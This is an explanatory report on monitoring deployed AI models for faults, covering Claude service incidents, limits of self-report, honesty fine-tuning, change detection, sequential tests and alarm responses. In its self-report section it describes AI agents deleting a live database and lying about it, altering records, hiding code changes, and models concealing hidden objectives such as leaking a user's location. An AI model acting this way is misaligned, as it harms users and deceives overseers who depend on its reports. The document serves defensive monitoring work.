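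### What revealed the faults in Claude and what missed them

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A conversation that started on the wrong server usually stayed there, so some users had a bad experience while others saw nothing unusual. The second bug produced the Thai characters. The third, in the compiler for one type of chip, sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

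Users' complaints revealed the faults, but slowly. In early August the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, it reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations.

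Benchmarks, safety evaluations, engineers' spot checks and trial releases to small groups had all missed the problem. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from March and April 2026, when three changes made the company's coding agent worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, a deliberate trade-off that users disliked. Another added a line to the system message limiting the length of replies. This change passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop.

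The remaining change was a bug. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff, who used the product every day. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed the bug but before it introduced the length limit.

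Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions Claude reporting that anything was wrong with it. It may have done so in some conversations, since models sometimes remark on a strange word in their own output. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code change to review, along with the related code, it found the bug. Opus 4.6, one of the models the bug had affected, did not. This is a single case, and the model was reading code rather than noticing its own condition.

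Faults that produce error messages are much easier to handle. On 27 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began failing more often than usual. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists the first notice at 10:34 and a deployed fix at 10:40, six minutes later. The fault may have started earlier, but this is still far shorter than five weeks. Monitoring for impairment is mostly needed for faults that leave the system running and its answers fluent.

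### Risks of relying on self-report

The most obvious risk is false reassurance. A model that misses most faults will usually say that it is fine, and people may then skip other checks. An operator can avoid this by never letting a good self-report cancel or delay another check.

False alarms do damage more gradually. In the earlier worked example, the model could produce up to 150 false reports for every correct one. Engineers who investigate these reports by hand will probably stop reading them within days and then miss the correct one. A single self-report should therefore reach a person only if an automatic check that takes little compute also finds a problem.

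A model's training and the wording of the question also affect its answers. The fine-tuned models that behaved harmfully, for example, still called themselves aligned. Wording can matter even when a model has been trained to be candid. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that one such model readily admitted to having a secret objective, but questions about whether it had been harmful worked less well. They suspect that earlier training had made it averse to calling itself "harmful" or "unsafe".

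An attacker may also control what a model reports about itself. In the same experiments, the system message gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. Without special training, the model denied having one every time. Anyone who can plant an instruction in a model's context can also instruct it to report that all is well, without access to the model's internals.

Finally, a model may misreport to serve its own goals. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live company database and then lied about it when questioned. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. In some of the blog's cases, a model acted against the user's instructions for its own reasons, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Detecting such faults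 calls for evidence that the model can't edit, because both its answers and its working notes may be false.

### Training a model to admit things

Li and colleagues tried to make models more honest under questioning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers falsely. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly in both. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the false answers, so the model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

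The researchers ran tests on much longer tasks, with 20 to 150 turns. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors to a conference, while its system message secretly told it to use only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. In another, it had to plan a day trip and secretly share the user's location with an outside address. Afterwards, the researchers used a multiple-choice question to ask the model whether it had a hidden objective.

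F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. The model's F1 score rose from 0 before training to 0.98 afterwards. When it had no hidden objective, it falsely claimed one in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, compared with none before training. The trained model was more open about the objective and just as capable of carrying it out.

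A small amount of training had a large effect, but it has limits for detecting impairment. The hidden objective was written in the system message, where the model could reread it, but changed weights or a faulty chip leave no such text. The model also reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

One follow-up experiment suggests a deeper limit. The researchers collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to call those answers false, which was correct, removed most of the improvement in honesty, while training it to call them true, in line with what it seemed to believe, restored much of it. The training apparently makes a model more willing to say what it already believes, so it probably wouldn't help with a fault the model hasn't detected.

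The training also made the model less likely to follow the system message when a user's request conflicted with it. The rate fell from 72% to 61%. An operator can avoid this by training only a copy of the model and showing it the original's transcripts. Li and colleagues found that this copy detected hidden objectives almost as well but recovered fewer details. It was also easier to mislead with a decoy, an innocent second objective included in the system message as a cover story.

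### A monitoring procedure

A system that doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge can still make use of its reports. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Record a baseline while the system is known to work, including its pass rate on test questions, its usual scores and how often it reports faults.
2. Send questions with known answers through the live system at regular intervals.
3. Keep instructions, saved notes and logs of actions where the model can read them but not change them.
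4. Have a fresh instance or a different model review a sample of the work, and all work with serious consequences.
5. Log every unprompted remark that something is wrong, with the server, model version and settings that produced it.
6. Decide in advance what will trigger a pause, a restart from a saved state or a handover to a person.

The details in step 5 matter because in 2025 Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. If Claude had made enough unprompted remarks, counting them for each type of server could have helped make that connection. This would also have complied with the privacy rules, since software can count the remarks without an engineer reading the conversations.

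Unprompted remarks can also reveal a fault in the test environment. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The models discounted the evidence that their environment was real and carried on. If a model in such a test remarks that a system looks real, the software should pause the run immediately, because the remark takes little effort to check and ignoring it could harm someone outside the test.

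### Checking whether the model has changed

Companies that use a model through a provider's interface can't inspect its weights or servers, but they can test cheaply whether its behavior has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method averages ten requests and compares the averages with earlier ones. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running 100 algebra questions.

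The researchers monitored 189 services this way for over four months and found 37 likely changes. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities.

A later method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two first tokens are tied for most likely. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by $d$, and no other token comes close, the probability of the first at temperature $T$ is

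$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

When $d$ is zero, each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the model raises $d$ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, one token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.2%, but at 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%. A few requests at the lowest temperature are enough to show that the other token has stopped appearing.

This method found eight lasting changes in 23 days of daily checks on 53 services. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

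These methods detect change but don't distinguish degradation from improvement. The first Claude bug would also have been hard to detect with them, because more than 99% of requests still went to the right servers at first. An operator also needs questions with known answers, which measure quality directly.

Judging from the Claude cases, each of these questions should start a new conversation, because a long-running session may stay on a healthy server. They should also go through the same product that customers use. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code but not Anthropic's API, so checks sent through the API would have missed them. Some checks should copy unusual patterns of use, such as returning to a session after an hour.

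The questions must also be hard enough to reveal a fault. One way to choose them is to damage a test copy of the system on purpose and keep the questions on which its pass rate falls.

### A sequential test for a falling pass rate

A healthy model won't pass every check, so the operator needs a rule for telling bad luck from a real decline. Testing an agent a fixed number of times is expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that running 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. It recommends Abraham Wald's sequential test, which updates a running total after every check and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

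Suppose the pass rate is normally 95% and the operator wants to know if it has fallen to 85%. The test compares how likely each result is under the two rates. A pass is slightly less likely after a fall, and a failure is three times as likely:

$$\text{pass: } \ln\frac{0.85}{0.95} = -0.11 \qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.15}{0.05} = +1.10$$

The total starts at zero. The operator accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real fall, and these set the two stopping points:

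$$\text{alarm at } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.01} = 4.55 \qquad \text{all clear at } \ln\frac{0.05}{0.99} = -2.99$$

Five failures in a row raise the alarm, and 27 passes in a row give the all-clear. Results are usually more mixed. After a fall to 85%, the total rises on average by

$$0.85 \times (-0.111) + 0.15 \times 1.099 = 0.070$$

per check. The test ends at 4.55 in 95% of cases and at −2.99 in the other 5%, which gives an average of 4.18. The average number of checks is therefore about

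$$\frac{4.18}{0.070} \approx 60$$

The true figure is slightly higher because the last failure usually brings the total somewhat above 4.55. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 120 checks.

The figure of 60 applies when the test starts after the fall. If the fall comes partway through, the earlier passes count as evidence against it, so the test may take longer. An operator who wants continuous monitoring can start a new test after each all-clear, which gives another chance to detect a fault that the previous test missed.

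Each repeat of the test also adds another chance of a false alarm. On a healthy system, a test takes about 57 checks, so a 1% chance of a false alarm per test means roughly one every 5,700 checks. At 100 checks a day, that is about one every eight weeks, which most teams could tolerate.

Small faults are much harder to find. If every request affected by the first Claude bug had failed, a pass rate of 95% would have fallen to 94.2% when the bug affected 0.8% of requests. A sequential test designed for a fall of that size would need about 7,200 checks. At 100 checks a day, this would take ten weeks, by which time Anthropic had fixed the bug. At the 16% peak, the pass rate would have been about 80%, and the test for a fall to 85% would typically have raised the alarm after about 35 checks.

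Pooling results from different tasks can help detect small faults. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, give the invented example of a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, document appointments and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves something out in each task, but not often enough to attract attention. The hospital has to look at the omissions from all three tasks together to see that the model fails on inputs above a certain length.

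For example, suppose 2% of outputs normally have an omission, and reviewers find five with omissions in 100 outputs from each of three tasks. Chance alone would produce at least five in a given task about 5% of the time, but at least 15 in all 300 outputs only about 0.1% of the time.

### Choosing who reviews the work

A reviewer is most useful if the fault that affected the work doesn't affect the review. The choice therefore depends on the kind of fault:

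| Possible fault | Fresh instance of the same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Long context or changed persona | Helps if it gets the task and the result without the whole conversation | Helps in the same way |
| Planted text or a false note | Helps only if it doesn't read or trust the same text | Same limitation |
| Changed weights | Has the same fault | Helps |
| Serving fault | Helps only on a different, healthy server | Helps if it doesn't share the faulty system |

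A reviewer also needs enough context to find problems. Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug when it had the related code. But the more of a session a reviewer reads, the more likely it is to read the text that misled the first model. The protected record helps because a reviewer can compare the user's original instructions with the actions the software logged before reading the agent's explanation, or without reading it at all.

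Kellogg and colleagues recommend that hospitals use models and automatic measures to screen outputs often and cheaply, and have people review the flagged cases. They add that the screening models need validation and supervision too. Human reviewers may also come to trust the system too readily or lose the skill to spot its errors.

### Combining warnings

One warning about a rare fault is usually false, but several together can be convincing. They are less convincing if something other than the fault could have caused them all.

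Suppose 1 session in 1,000 has a fault, so the odds are 1 to 999. A certain warning appears in 50% of faulty sessions and 5% of healthy ones, which makes it ten times as likely with a fault as without. It multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the chance of a fault to about 1%. A second warning with the same rates, and independent of the first within both groups of sessions, multiplies the odds by 10 again:

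$$\frac{1}{999} \times 10 \times 10 = \frac{100}{999} \qquad \text{chance of a fault} = \frac{100}{1{,}099} \approx 9\%$$

If the second warning only repeats the first, the chance stays at about 1%. This would happen if one program raised an alarm when the model's stated confidence was low and another raised one when the model said it was unsure.

Most pairs of warnings lie somewhere in between. To find out how much the second one adds, a tester looks only at the trials that produced the first warning, *A*, and asks how often the second, *B*, appears among them:

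$$\text{factor for the second warning} = \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{fault})}{P(B \mid A, \text{no fault})}$$

If *B* appears in 90% of faulty trials and 45% of healthy ones, it is twice as common in faulty trials, and seeing it raises the chance of a fault only from about 1% to about 2%.

A self-report and a fresh instance's review of the same transcript may both respond to an odd but harmless prompt, so their factors shouldn't simply be multiplied. The same goes for an uncertainty score and the model's own statement that it is unsure. A self-report and a failed checksum on a saved note are less likely to share a cause, since the checksum doesn't depend on how the conversation reads. A self-report is therefore more informative when combined with checks that don't use the model.

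### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on its cost as well as the chance of a fault. A response that costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ when there is a fault is worth making if the chance of a fault is greater than $C/L$. If a wrong payment would cost £500, a short automatic pause that costs £1 is worth it if the chance of a fault is above 0.2%, so a single warning from the example is enough. Asking a person to check costs £20 and is worth it above 4%, which takes both warnings, provided they are independent.

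The evidence for restarting a task is discouraging when the alarm only predicts that the task will fail. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. After 20,000 tokens of a run, their predictors could identify hard tasks to some extent. But when the same agent had both solved and failed a task, the predictors distinguished the successful attempts from the failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

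They then used the recordings to estimate what would have happened if the agent had abandoned doubtful runs and started again within the same total token budget. Letting the run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 settings they compared. With one agent and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 46.2% of tasks, while restarting the lower-scoring half of runs solved 41.5%. Restarting discarded the work already done and left less of the budget for the next attempt.

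These were ordinary failures, and restarting doesn't make a hard task easier, but it may help with an impairment. A new session removes a drifted persona and a cluttered context, and it removes planted text unless that text is also in a saved file. It doesn't fix changed weights, and it fixes a serving fault only if the new session runs on a healthy server. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) argues for judging an alarm together with the action that follows it, since an accurate alarm is useless if the action doesn't help.

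A restart can be more worthwhile if it keeps some of the old work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) describes a system that stops coding runs likely to fail and passes their code edits to a new attempt. In one setting, this raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing raised it to 66.8%. Letting the agent finish its current edits before stopping reduced the share of wrongly stopped runs that were ruined from 18.8% to 8.8%.

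Waiting makes less sense after a sign of tampering, because the agent may do harm in the meantime. Saved work can also carry a fault into the new session, for example through a file containing planted instructions. In that case, the restart should use a state saved before the earliest sign of trouble and reload the instructions from the protected record.

An operator could start with rules like these and adjust them after testing:

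| Trigger | First response | Next step if the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| One self-report or unusual score | Rerun the last step on a healthy copy | Pause the session |
| A rule is missing from a summary | Restore it from the protected record | Review the actions taken since the summary |
| A saved note fails its checksum | Pause, and restore the last valid version | Restart from a state saved before the change |
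| The sequential test raises an alarm | Send new sessions to servers or a version that still passes | Ask an engineer to find the cause |
| Two independent warnings before a payment or deletion | Hand over to a person | Keep the action blocked until someone approves it |

The software around the model has to enforce these rules, because an impaired or manipulated model might not follow them. The model can still be allowed to request a pause, but it shouldn't be able to cancel one.

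Someone also has to be responsible for finding the cause, and Kellogg and colleagues advise organisations to name that person in advance and agree on methods for diagnosing faults and restoring performance. They also want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI. Otherwise a hospital may detect that its model has deteriorated but be unable to switch it off because too few staff can still do the work.
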